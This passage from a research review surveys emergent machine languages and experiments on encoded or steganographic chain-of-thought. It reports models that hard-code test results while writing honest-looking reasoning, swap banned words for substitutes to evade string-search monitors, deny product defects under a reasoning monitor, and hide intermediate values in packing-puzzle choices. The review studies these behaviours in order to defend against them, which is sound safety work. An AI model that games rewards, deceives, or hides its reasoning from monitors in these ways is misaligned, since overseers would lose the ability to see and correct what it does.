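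The researchers tried two more rewards. The first came from a language model that scored how fluent the English was. The second came from a system that matched captions to pictures, and rewarded English that fitted a photograph of the scene in the original sentence. The table gives results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. The rows with a fluency reward use a language model trained on image captions, which resemble the sentences in the task.

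| Training | English | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First agent frozen, second trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task and picture rewards | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task and fluency rewards | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| All three rewards | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With the task reward alone, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose by 8 points. Improving the German did not require making the English that much less readable. Freezing the first agent, which made drift impossible, still produced most of the improvement, and adding both extra rewards produced better German than unrestricted drift did. The drifted English was also not an especially efficient code, because it was so repetitive that the researchers had to cap its length. One message ended with "table" six times in a row.

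Some of the drift created private meanings. One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences whose reference translation contained "child". Nothing in its training data linked the two words, so the agents must have acquired this meaning while training together. The second agent still produced the correct German word for "child".

The fluency reward alone did not eliminate substitutions of this kind, because it measures whether a sentence is plausible English, not whether it means the same thing as the French sentence. Lee and colleagues give the invented example of two agents who use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. In the experiment, a language model rated the English from fluency-only training as slightly more natural than the English from training with all three rewards, but it was further from the correct translation. Fluency-only training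 also filled the messages with stray quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text. The researchers found no substitutions like "punk" once they added the picture reward.

The safeguards therefore did not reduce performance here, but they depended on suitable data. A language model trained on Wikipedia text brought the English score back up only to 21.63, and the picture reward required a photograph for every training sentence. Even the best combination scored about one point below the original English.

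### Codes between language-model agents

The agents of 2017 and 2019 were small networks with limited English. Experiments with large pretrained models test whether agents that already write fluently will still invent a language. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) paired models that can process both pictures and text. A sender described one of ten pictures, and a receiver had to pick it out. The researchers gave the models instructions but no further training.

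When the sender could use ordinary language but only one word, GPT-4o made up a new word for 46% of flags and 64% of computer-generated arrangements of shapes. Some of these words were transparent, such as "Surfdog", and others were opaque, such as "blorple". Qwen2-VL invented none. With a limit of two words, GPT-4o's rate fell to between zero and 1%, so the coinages were a response to the one-word limit.

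The researchers then told senders to devise a concise language for the set of pictures. At about ten characters per description, GPT-4o pairs identified 89% of the flags, compared with 79% using ordinary language. The dictionary was usually little more than a list of labels, and GPT-4o's averaged 10.6 entries for ten pictures. Some entries built on others. For example, "zorp" meant a matte cylinder, "plok" meant a small cube, and "snarp" meant a zorp close to a plok.

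Outsiders could partly read these languages. Fifteen people who had not seen GPT-4o's dictionaries chose the right flag for 85% of ordinary descriptions and 43% of one-word descriptions in the concise language. Guessing would give 10%. In a third condition, the researchers asked for a language that an uninformed observer could not follow, and people still chose correctly 31% of the time from descriptions of up to five words. A second copy of GPT-4o, also without the dictionary, scored 97%, 71% and 53% in the three conditions. Similar models evidently shared some associations that people lacked. Because GPT-4o was told to conceal its meaning in the third condition, the results measure its ability to do so and are not evidence that models conceal things unprompted.

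Part of a code's meaning may also lie outside its words. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini play 200 rounds of a similar game with eight objects, four of which were shown in each round. In one version, the agents could see only their last 20 rounds, yet they ended with 66% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, even though on average three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object. The receiver resolved the ambiguity by looking at which objects were shown, which someone who saw only the messages could not have done.

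The language also depends on who reads it. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, found that ambiguous words were more common in languages that models developed with each other than in those they developed with human partners. The languages developed with humans were more like those that people develop among themselves. This agrees with Lewis and colleagues' finding that a fixed, human-like partner kept the learner close to English.

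Larger groups can settle on shared words as well. In an experiment described by City St George's, University of London, researchers formed groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents and repeatedly paired members at random. Both agents in a pair chose a name from a common pool and earned a reward if their choices matched. The groups formed conventions even though each agent had a record of only its own recent encounters. But the researchers supplied the names, so the agents did not have to invent a language.

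The evidence from uncontrolled groups is weaker. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that called English wordy and wasteful and proposed a system of 256 logical symbols. The paper presents this as a step towards "language encryption", but the example shows only a proposal, not a language in use. Each symbol could also convey at most 8 bits, about half the limit for an ordinary token. Kahn writes that it is unclear how much of Moltbook the agents wrote unaided. An investigator traced two of the most widely shared screenshots about private communication to human accounts that were marketing messaging apps, and found that a third showed a post that did not exist.

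### Differences from a model reasoning alone

CycleGAN's second network received only the map, and the German translator received only the English, so neither could use anything the previous model left out. A model reasoning alone still has access to the question and much of its earlier internal computation, so it has less information to hide in its text.

Pretrained models also start with much stronger habits. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, a review by Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), defines emergent-language research as the study of agents without pretraining. Such agents must invent a code to communicate at all. Lee and colleagues did begin with trained translators, but these were single-layer networks with 256 internal units, and their English was far easier to disrupt.

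A single model, however, reads its own text, so it does not first need to agree on a code with a partner. Kahn also contrasts the 2017 bots, which learned from rewards, with Moltbook's agents, whose weights no longer change. This difference is a good reason to doubt that a code arose on Moltbook, but it is less reassuring about reasoning models, which companies train extensively with rewards for final answers.

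In most of the newer agent experiments, researchers explicitly ask the models to develop a code. *When LLMs Develop Languages* comes closest to studying a model reasoning alone. Several models devise compact notations for working through problems, and the method keeps those that give correct answers in fewer tokens, whether or not people can read them. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) had two models from different companies develop a code without changing either model's weights. A separate program rewrote each model's instructions based on its results. The method succeeded in only some runs of the harder of two games, but when it succeeded, the instructions contained the rules of the code in plain text. If a model learned a code through training, the rules would be in its weights, and there would be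 no such record to read.

The picture reward has no obvious counterpart for reasoning either. A photograph can show whether "punk" means a child, but few steps in a proof or a plan have an independent record of their intended meaning.

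## Training experiments that penalise or reward the reasoning text

A model that loses reward for something in its chain of thought can change its behaviour, leave the thought out of the text, or write it in another form. Only the last of these produces encoded reasoning, and only if the model relies on the text to do the task. Researchers have observed all three responses in single models trained with reinforcement learning, which is more direct evidence than that from the earlier translation and negotiation models. Most of the models left out the penalised content, and the few codes that appeared were either very simple or useless for the task.

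### Banned words and their substitutes

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* contains the clearest example of a code. Skaf and colleagues penalised models for using words that they needed to solve a task. The reward was the score for the answer minus a penalty for forbidden strings in the chain of thought.

For the first two tasks, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It received 1 point for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for a wrong one. A string search counted the forbidden strings, and the penalty was 1 − e^(−kn), where n is the count and k sets how steeply the penalty rises. In the coin-flip task described below, k was 0.075, so the penalty was 0.53 points for ten forbidden words and 0.07 for one. Removing the last forbidden word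 raised the reward about twice as much as going from ten to nine, so the pressure did not fade as the words became rare. A separate penalty for very short responses stopped the model from writing nothing.

In a multiplication task, the researchers banned the asterisk, and the model wrote "times" instead. When they banned seven strings, including "times" and "by", it switched to the typesetting command for a multiplication dot. When they banned about 70 synonyms and symbols, it used a Unicode character that looks almost the same as an asterisk but wasn't on the list. The string search missed all of these substitutes, but a person would have little trouble reading them.

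The coin-flip task produced something closer to a private language. Each question gave the coin's starting side and then, for every flip, whether the coin landed on the same side as before. The model had to work out the final side without writing "heads", "tails" or their initials. In the successful run, it wrote "R" and "L". In other runs during development, it used "S" and "D", or "P" and "D". None of these letters has an obvious connection to "heads" or "tails".

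To test whether the model relied on the letters, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of the chain of thought for 320 questions. When they always entered "R" for the first flip, accuracy fell from 98% to 56%, and when they always entered "L", it fell to 55%. Accuracy stayed at 98% when they used the same opening without a letter. If a fixed letter is right for half of the questions, a model that always followed it would score about 50%, because an error in the first state reverses every later one. On that assumption, the model recovered from only about one wrong letter in eight.

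Only one of three runs in the final set-up learned this code, even though the researchers had tuned the training to encourage exploration. The model learned it faster when its instructions suggested a code, or when the researchers inserted ready-made encoded solutions into the training batches. These results fit the objection that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally.

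### Names that training never penalised

In a third task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed. Training penalised it for writing certain characters' names. The test stories also contained names that had never appeared in training, so the researchers could see whether the model had memorised substitutes for the penalised names or learned something more general.

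The model began to avoid both sets of names almost immediately, replacing them with initials, nicknames, generic nouns, other people's names and Chinese transliterations. Its score on the questions dropped when names had nearly disappeared from the reasoning, and recovered as the substitutes became more common. Skaf and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general method of encoding names.

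The evidence for this is weaker than in the coin-flip task. The model could already answer many of the questions before training, and the researchers did not report changing a substitute name to see whether the answer changed. Some of their examples also look more like confusion than a code. In one, the model decides that a name in the question must be a typing error and reasons about a different character. In another, it treats "Mixology" as a person's name. The model may therefore have generalised mainly by avoiding names as a category, with some loss of coherence.

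The details of the training also affected how the model responded to the penalty. When an early version of the reward added the task score to the penalty, the model stopped trying to answer and wrote random tokens that weren't names. The researchers switched to a harmonic mean, which is low unless both parts of the score are high. Early prompts also asked for answers in lowercase, and the model began to write the characters' names in lowercase to get past the search. The researchers removed the instruction because it had led the model to this way of evading the penalty.

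A string search can easily tell whether a model has avoided a word, but not whether a person could still follow the reasoning. Writing "j" for Julia defeats the search but would hardly slow a person down. A reader could easily work out even "R" and "L" by comparing a few lines of reasoning with the question. Skaf and colleagues define hidden reasoning relative to a particular monitor and recommend repeating the work with stronger monitors. Their results show that a penalty can make a model replace words it still needs, but not that a model can hide reasoning in text that satisfies a competent reader.

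The banned words were also harmless, and the tasks gave the model nothing to conceal. The researchers worry that penalising a model for something trivial, such as swearing, might teach it a habit of hiding that carries over to dangerous plans. Their experiment with names makes some carry-over plausible, but only between very similar things.

### Monitors that look for cheating

A language model that reads the whole chain of thought is harder to evade with synonyms. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one as a monitor and included its verdict in the training reward. Thoughts about cheating disappeared from the reasoning, but the cheating continued. Skaf and colleagues point out that this does not demonstrate encoding, because the remaining text may not have carried the information needed to cheat. The model could have planned the cheat internally and written innocent-looking reasoning.

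Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reproduced the pattern on a smaller scale in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote short Python programs and had access to two of the three tests for each one. The task reward depended only on those two tests, so the model could earn it by writing their expected results into the program instead of solving the problem. A monitor based on the same model checked the reasoning, and training gave a higher reward when the monitor detected no sign of cheating.

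Under this pressure, the model cheated less for about 400 steps. It then learned to write reasoning that looked honest, and went back to cheating. The researchers had prepared the model with a few examples of cheating so that it would try both approaches. The experiment therefore shows what happens once a model knows how to cheat, but little about how often it would discover cheating by itself.

The resulting text was not encoded. A language model gave it 4.00 out of 4 for legibility but 1.67 for coverage, meaning the reasoning was easy to follow but left out much of what led to the program. Training without the monitor produced even lower coverage, 0.81. The monitor nevertheless judged that reasoning more accurately, so a fuller explanation can evidently be more misleading.

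### Obscured reasoning without a penalty for it

Two further tasks in the same study show that reasoning can become misleading when training never scores it. In one, the model answered hard mathematics questions, and the grader was deliberately flawed so that it accepted any negative number as correct. In the other, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and earned the reward if the result compiled, even though a statement with no real content compiles easily.

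When trained with only the task reward, the models learned to write what looked like real working, often with correct intermediate steps, and then to submit an answer that exploited the flaw. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the problem worse, but leaving the verdict out would not have solved the problem.

This differs somewhat from the feedback spillover that Schulz described, because the reward did not penalise mentions of cheating anywhere. It just did not require the answer to follow from the working. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Anwar and colleagues, does cite evidence of spillover from answers to reasoning. In that research, supervising a model's outputs led it to obscure its reasoning, including on tasks it had not trained on. Keeping monitors away from the chain of thought therefore removes only one of the sources of pressure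 on it.

Training on documents can have a similar effect without any reward. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) with GPT-OSS-120B acting as a customer-support agent. They first trained it on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects. Further documents described a monitor that read its reasoning and would have it shut down for thinking about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. The share of relevant conversations in which the model denied defects rose from 0.7% to 55.6%, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 39.5% of the denials.

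### A task on which a code would pay

The earlier study by Anwar and colleagues also includes a task designed so that encoded reasoning would earn the highest reward. The model solved equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, where the answer is 95. It earned reward for giving the right answer and for making a monitor predict, from the reasoning alone, that the answer would be wrong. A model that needed to write out its working could satisfy both conditions by writing it in a form that only it could read.

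When the reward depended only on correct answers, a model with 3 billion parameters solved nearly all the equations in about 150 tokens of clear working. After the researchers added the reward for misleading the monitor, the model took the cruder approach of leaving steps out and trying to do them internally. Its responses shrank to about 100 tokens and the monitor rejected almost all of them, but accuracy fell to about 60% and the model still did not develop a code.

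The researchers then added a reward for reasoning from which the model itself could predict its answer. This made omission less attractive and encoding more so. The five runs ended in different ways:

- One run stopped misleading the monitor and wrote out nearly every step.
- Three runs combined missing steps with deliberate-looking mistakes, which the model ignored when it gave its answer.
- One run produced reasoning that the monitor could not follow and that predicted the model's own answers extremely well, but the model failed the task.

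In the run with unreadable reasoning, the researchers told the monitor not to reject reasoning just because it looked incomplete, so the model could not mislead the monitor by leaving things out. The result is the closest this study comes to a private language created by training, and the model's answers were mostly wrong.

A model with 7 billion parameters misled the monitor more successfully. Even against the stricter monitor, it eventually succeeded about 90% of the time, although training took much longer. In that setting, adding the reward for predictable answers almost fully restored the monitor's accuracy. The same reward can therefore lead one model to reason openly and another to use a code, depending on which strategies each model can find.

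Skaf and colleagues also cite experiments in which groups of models developed ways to send hidden messages under pressure from their environment, although passing on a known fact is easier than reasoning in a hidden form.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Some kinds of readability pressure make text more useful to readers. In an early example, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. They first rewarded only correct answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

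The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role. At the start of each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones. They wanted a verifier that would accept correct solutions and reject every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could produce.

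Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People also got better at checking these solutions, although the reward used no human judgements. By the end, contractors could check the helpful prover's work about as well as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only on correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

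The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. A verifier ten times smaller than that range made training unstable, perhaps because it could not judge the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover led to good answers but poor legibility.

This verifier had an advantage over the monitors in the cheating experiments because each new version was trained on solutions that earlier versions had wrongly accepted. Its task was also simpler, because the researchers knew the right answer to every problem and could identify each of its mistakes. Nobody has a comparable set of answers for judging whether a model's reasoning reveals its intentions.

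A solution can also be easy to check without showing how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish these two properties and suggest that separating the working from the proof might reduce the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries a version of this by keeping the model that solves the problem fixed and training a translator to turn its solutions into a form that is easier to verify. Legibility improved without a loss of accuracy, though the researchers had not yet measured the improvement in a study with people. The arrangement is weak for safety monitoring because the monitor would read the translator's account, while the solver's own reasoning would remain unconstrained.

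### Reasoning that predicts the model's own output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues calculate their reward for informative reasoning as follows:

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

Here x is the question, z_i is a chain of thought, o_i is its output and |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. π is the probability the model assigns to the output, and n is the number of chains sampled for the question.

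Suppose a model samples four chains for the café question, and one leads to the single-token output "57". If "57" has a probability of 0.8 after that chain and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.275 and that chain's reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If all four chains make "57" equally likely, the reward is zero, however clear they are. The model learns most from questions where different reasoning leads to different outputs. The method also caps the reward for chains that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the weaker ones.

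The unreadable run in the equation task shows why the later method also limits how far the meaning of a text can move from its meaning in the starting model. If "tansy" did not lead the starting model to answer 57, the method penalises giving it that meaning. Limiting only the overall mix of answers would not prevent this, because the model could keep the same mix while changing which text led to each answer. Because the limit applies only to new meanings, it would not penalise a code that the starting model already used.

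Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded. One was GPT-OSS-120B after 200 steps of training with a length penalty. On hard science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered 42% on a broader set of exam questions and 24% on competition mathematics. A simple reward for longer reasoning did about as well on this model, which is unsurprising because the penalty had mainly removed reasoning steps.

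The second was a Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding the cheating from a monitor. The table compares the results of different kinds of further training. A genuine pass is a program that also passes the hidden test, and a false alarm is an honest program that the monitor flags.

| Further training | Cheated | Genuine pass | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
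| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Informative reasoning, no limit on new meanings | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Informative reasoning, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating, so most of this improvement came from the model cheating less often. The model rewarded for longer reasoning wrote almost as much but improved far less, so length does not explain the improvement. Without the limit on new meanings, the model cheated even less, but about two thirds of its programs failed the visible tests.

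The researchers also had one version of the model write programs from another version's reasoning. The new version mostly wrote reasoning that the old version would already have turned into correct programs. Training had replaced the original habit with another that the model already had, rather than teaching it to disclose the original one.

After training, the third model, the customer-support agent, denied defects in 24.5% of relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%. The reasoning did not get longer. The limit on new meanings had helped in the programming task, but when the researchers removed it here, the agent stopped denying defects altogether.

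The method also improved a model that had not been degraded first. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on harmful requests and used a monitor to predict, from partial reasoning, whether the final response would be safe. On one benchmark, the monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the reasoning became shorter.

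These are substantial gains, but none of the three degraded models was shown to use a private language. One left out steps, one wrote plausible English that did not match its programs, and one concealed its strategy in conversations with customers. Anwar and colleagues say that the limit may help prevent steganographic reasoning but cannot guarantee its absence. They also leave open whether the gains would survive further training or a determined attempt to evade a monitor.

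### What separates harmful pressure from helpful pressure

Training obscured reasoning most reliably when it penalised a model for expressing a thought but still rewarded the behaviour the thought served. Models penalised by a string search used substitute words, while those penalised by a more capable monitor omitted the thought or gave misleading explanations. Rewarding the reasoning text helped when the reward depended on more than the text's appearance, such as whether the solution was correct or how the text related to the output that followed. A reward for staying in one language neither obscures reasoning nor helps in this way, because it acts on vocabulary rather than content.

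Training only on final answers has given mixed results. It made the mathematics solutions at OpenAI unintelligible, and it produced misleading reasoning when the model could exploit a flaw in the grader. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and letting the model write more could reduce them even as its performance improved. This is discouraging because developers use long reasoning for the hardest problems, where the text is most useful for monitoring.

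## Tests of how well models can reason in code

Few of the models in these training experiments developed a code. They may have lacked the ability, or they may have found an easier way to earn the reward, such as leaving steps out. Capability tests help to separate these explanations by asking for the code directly. Researchers tell a model to reason in a code, show it how or train it on correct examples, and measure how well it does. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to learn the skill by accident, so the result is roughly an upper bound on what ordinary training would produce. Success shows that a model can reason in the code when encouraged, but not that it would do so unprompted.

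The reliability of the bound depends on how well the model is helped to use the code. A model that fails when given only written instructions may succeed after training, and a code that researchers choose may suit the model less well than one that develops during its own training.

### Reading a cipher and thinking in it

In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) tested undisguised encoded reasoning in 28 ciphers, counting translation and compression as ciphers along with encryption. For each cipher, they prompted and fine-tuned (further trained on a chosen set of examples) up to 10 models to reason in it, then measured the models' accuracy on mathematics problems.

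A model's accuracy could fall sharply when it reasoned in a cipher, even one it could easily translate into English. A model translating a cipher starts with text that already contains the ideas, whereas a model reasoning in one has to work out each idea and encipher it as it goes. This helps monitoring, because a second copy of the model could translate a cipher that the first can barely reason in.

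Frontier models reasoned accurately in rot13, a simple letter substitution long used online to hide spoilers, but struggled with lesser-known ciphers. Models' ability to reason in a cipher correlated with how often it appears in pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. Fine-tuning on more examples improved this ability only slowly.

A private language that emerged in training would not appear in pretraining data, so these results suggest that it would be hard for a model to use at first. The correlation is not conclusive, since well-known ciphers may also be simpler than obscure ones. The experiments are also weaker evidence about a private language that begins with a handful of new words in otherwise ordinary English, because a cipher re-encodes everything the model writes.

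### Hiding, encoding and doing both

A monitor would notice a page of cipher even if it couldn't read it. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* is the most thorough test of whether models can also disguise their reasoning. Schulz and colleagues gave models an ordinary request to answer in normal prose, a separate step-by-step calculation, and a scheme for recording the calculation's intermediate results in the prose. Most of the schemes used surface formatting and left the meaning of the answer unchanged. The researchers compared three behaviours:

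- **Steganographic messaging:** the prompt supplied the numbers, and the model only had to hide them in its answer.
- **Undisguised encoded reasoning:** the model did the calculation in words with no apparent meaning, without answering another request.
- **Steganographic reasoning:** the model did the calculation itself and recorded each step inside its answer to the ordinary request.

The models did all this in their visible answers, with their chains of thought switched off. Models have limited control over their chains of thought, and the researchers wanted to measure the skill without that obstacle.

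One of the hidden calculations was a running total that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number m:

s_t = (s_(t−1) + x_t) mod m

Here x_t is the number added at step t, and s_t is the total after that step. If m is 3 and the inputs are 7, 5 and 8, the totals are 1, 0 and 2. When m is 2 and the inputs are zeros and ones, the task amounts to tracking a switch that each 1 flips and each 0 leaves alone.

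A transformer can work out such totals in parallel without writing anything down, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used its hidden notes. The researchers therefore added a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges the cups. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow only a limited number of moves internally, so a long enough game requires written notes. The theory doesn't establish that the ten moves used in the prompting tests are enough.

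The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for content that seemed to serve a purpose other than the visible request. The researchers counted an answer as covert if it scored 3 or less.

### The same order under every method

Schulz and colleagues first gave eight frontier models a description of the scheme and some worked examples. Several models could hide supplied numbers both accurately and covertly, but essentially none could when they had to calculate the numbers themselves. The models typically encoded the first few steps correctly and then did no better than chance. According to the researchers, the models worked out the first few values internally and wrote them into the text, which is only messaging. To go further, the models would have had to read the hidden values back and build on them.

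The final answers support this explanation. In the shell game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than when it answered immediately. GPT-5.5 did better with the undisguised code after only a few examples, but it didn't learn the disguised version no matter how many examples it was given. Claude models often refused to attempt these tasks, so the researchers excluded those models.

Reinforcement learning produced the same order. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a five-step task with two possible states, rewarding it for each correctly encoded value and reducing the reward when the monitor was suspicious. The model learned the undisguised code almost at once and messaging within about 100 training steps. In steganographic reasoning, it encoded only 69% of values correctly at step 760, where guessing would give 50%. It got the first value right but was close to chance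 from the third onwards. Messaging carried the same penalty for suspicion, so the pressure to be covert doesn't explain the failure. Letting the model design its own scheme didn't help.

Supervised training on correct examples gives a better upper bound than reinforcement learning, because the model does not have to find the right behaviour by chance. The table shows how many training steps each model needed before it encoded 95% of the hidden values correctly. For runs that fell short, it gives the step at which the researchers stopped the run and the accuracy at that point. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33% on the running total and 20% on the shell game.

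| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Stopped at 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | Stopped at 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Stopped at 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Stopped at 19,000 (50%) |
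| Inkling | 1,000 | Stopped at 2,000 (36%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Every model learned the undisguised code within 200 steps. When models learned steganographic reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as messaging. Five of the eleven attempts failed, with no obvious pattern. GPT-OSS-120B learned the shell game but not the running total, while Lightning-30B learned neither.

Some of the failures are stronger evidence than others. Lightning-30B got about ten times as much training as it needed to learn messaging. Inkling, the largest model, got only twice as much, and so did Qwen in the shell game. Those two runs could easily have ended too soon, since Qwen needed 20 times as much training to learn the running total as it did to learn messaging.

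The undisguised code here was much easier than most of the ciphers that Guo and colleagues tested, probably because the models had to represent at most five possible values, so a few code words were enough. A model solving a mathematics problem in cipher has to encode everything it would otherwise write in English.

### A cover with many arbitrary choices

Models learned steganographic reasoning under all three methods when the visible request was a packing puzzle. In this task, a model tries several ways of fitting weighted items into a limited space, then chooses the best. It can try almost any combination, so the ones it tries can encode hidden values without making the answer look wrong.

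GPT-5.5 succeeded from examples alone, unlike the other eight models tested. It encoded all 24 steps of a two-state calculation correctly and gave the right final answer 92% of the time. When it had to answer immediately, it was right 46% of the time, about the same as guessing, so it needed the hidden text to solve the problem.

With reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen model went from chance to perfect encoding of a nine-step calculation within about 20 training steps, but the reward unrealistically covered every hidden value. When Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the small model made no progress. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is about ten times larger, reached 100% accuracy by step 30 and began to record the intermediate values in its packing choices, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so.

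This is the study's most worrying result, because developers usually reward outcomes too. But the instructions still described the code and included a worked example, so the model only had to learn that the code was useful. In ordinary training, it would also have to invent the code and learn to interpret it.

The puzzle is unusual, but arbitrary choices are common in real work. Schulz and colleagues give the example of variable names in a program and recommend that monitors pay particular attention to such choices.

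### Whether the hidden text does any work

To check that the models relied on the hidden values, the researchers changed one value and let the model continue, much as Skaf and colleagues did with the letters in their coin-flip task.

The running total above had reached 2, so if the next input is 4, the correct new total is 0. Suppose the researchers change the recorded 2 to a 1. A model that relies on the record will write 2, because 1 plus 4 leaves a remainder of 2. If it writes 0, it has kept track of the true total some other way. If it writes 1, it has lost track of both the true total and the altered one.

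None of the successfully trained models returned to the true sequence when the error came after the first three or four values. Qwen, Inkling-Small and the models trained by reinforcement learning on the packing puzzle carried the error forward. Nemotron-3-Super and GPT-OSS-120B produced values that fitted neither the true sequence nor the one that followed from the error. Some models recovered from errors in the first few positions, the only positions that the models whose training failed had encoded correctly. This suggests that models can track about three or four steps internally and need the text for the rest.

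The evidence is good but not conclusive, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. A changed value puts the model in a situation it did not encounter in training. The test shows which source the model follows when its notes and its internal calculation disagree, but the model might use both when they agree.

*NEST*, a 2026 evaluation of 34 models, compared steganographic reasoning with plain reasoning, immediate answers and meaningless filler tokens. Models did better with filler than with steganographic text in every comparison.

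The same models could often hide information when they didn't have to reason. When given the numbers in advance, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly encoded every sequence of eight single digits. With four-digit numbers, it correctly encoded 92% of the numbers and 54% of the full sequences. The text therefore had enough room for the hidden values. *NEST* concludes that models fail because they have to calculate and encode at the same time. These results also partly fill the gap left by Claude's refusals in the other study.

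Schulz and colleagues propose a similar explanation, based on how much a model must do in one pass through its layers. In messaging, the model has to encode a given value while continuing the prose. In undisguised encoded reasoning, it has to decode the previous value, update it and encode the result. Steganographic reasoning requires all of these steps in the same pass. On the packing puzzle, the model doesn't have to work out anything else when making the choices that carry the code, so the task is almost the same as in the undisguised version.

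This hypothesis fits the results, but the researchers did not design their experiments to test it. If it is right, steganographic reasoning should become easier as models do more in each pass. GPT-5.5 and the larger Qwen model succeeded on the packing puzzle where less capable models failed, which is some evidence for this prediction.

The results could understate what the best models can do, because the researchers applied their strongest training methods mainly to small and medium-sized models and tested frontier models only by prompting. There may also be an easily learned scheme that works in any text and that nobody has thought of yet, although the models failed to find one when they designed their own. But tracking a ball under five cups is far simpler than planning an escape from a developer's control, so success at these tasks would not show that a model could hide a dangerous plan.

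### How well models control their reasoning text

Nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a deployed model. Schulz and colleagues mention three possible reasons: training puts little direct pressure on reasoning text, models have too little control over that text, and steganographic reasoning is hard to learn. Their experiments address only the last.

In March 2026, OpenAI tested how well models can control their reasoning. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes the test, CoT-Control, which has more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to reason entirely in lowercase or to avoid certain words connected with the problem. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

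The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They generally understood the instruction and often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but kept doing so. Telling them that a monitor was reading their reasoning raised the scores slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. In one 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score by more than a factor of ten.

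Following an instruction about capital letters is only a stand-in for hiding a plan from a monitor. The test also measures deliberate control, but a model could acquire a code without being able to adopt one on request if rewards gradually strengthened useful patterns of wording. OpenAI accepts that low scores do not guarantee monitorability, since direct pressure on the reasoning could still reduce monitorability.

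The low scores were also easy to raise. For the research organisation METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on 240 examples of their own reasoning, edited to follow instructions. Their average score on CoT-Control tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, even though the training instructions came from a different test. Excluding the one type of CoT-Control instruction that closely resembled the training reduced the average gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points. Nishimura-Gasparian takes this as a sign that the models already had the ability, since so little training was unlikely to have taught them a new skill.

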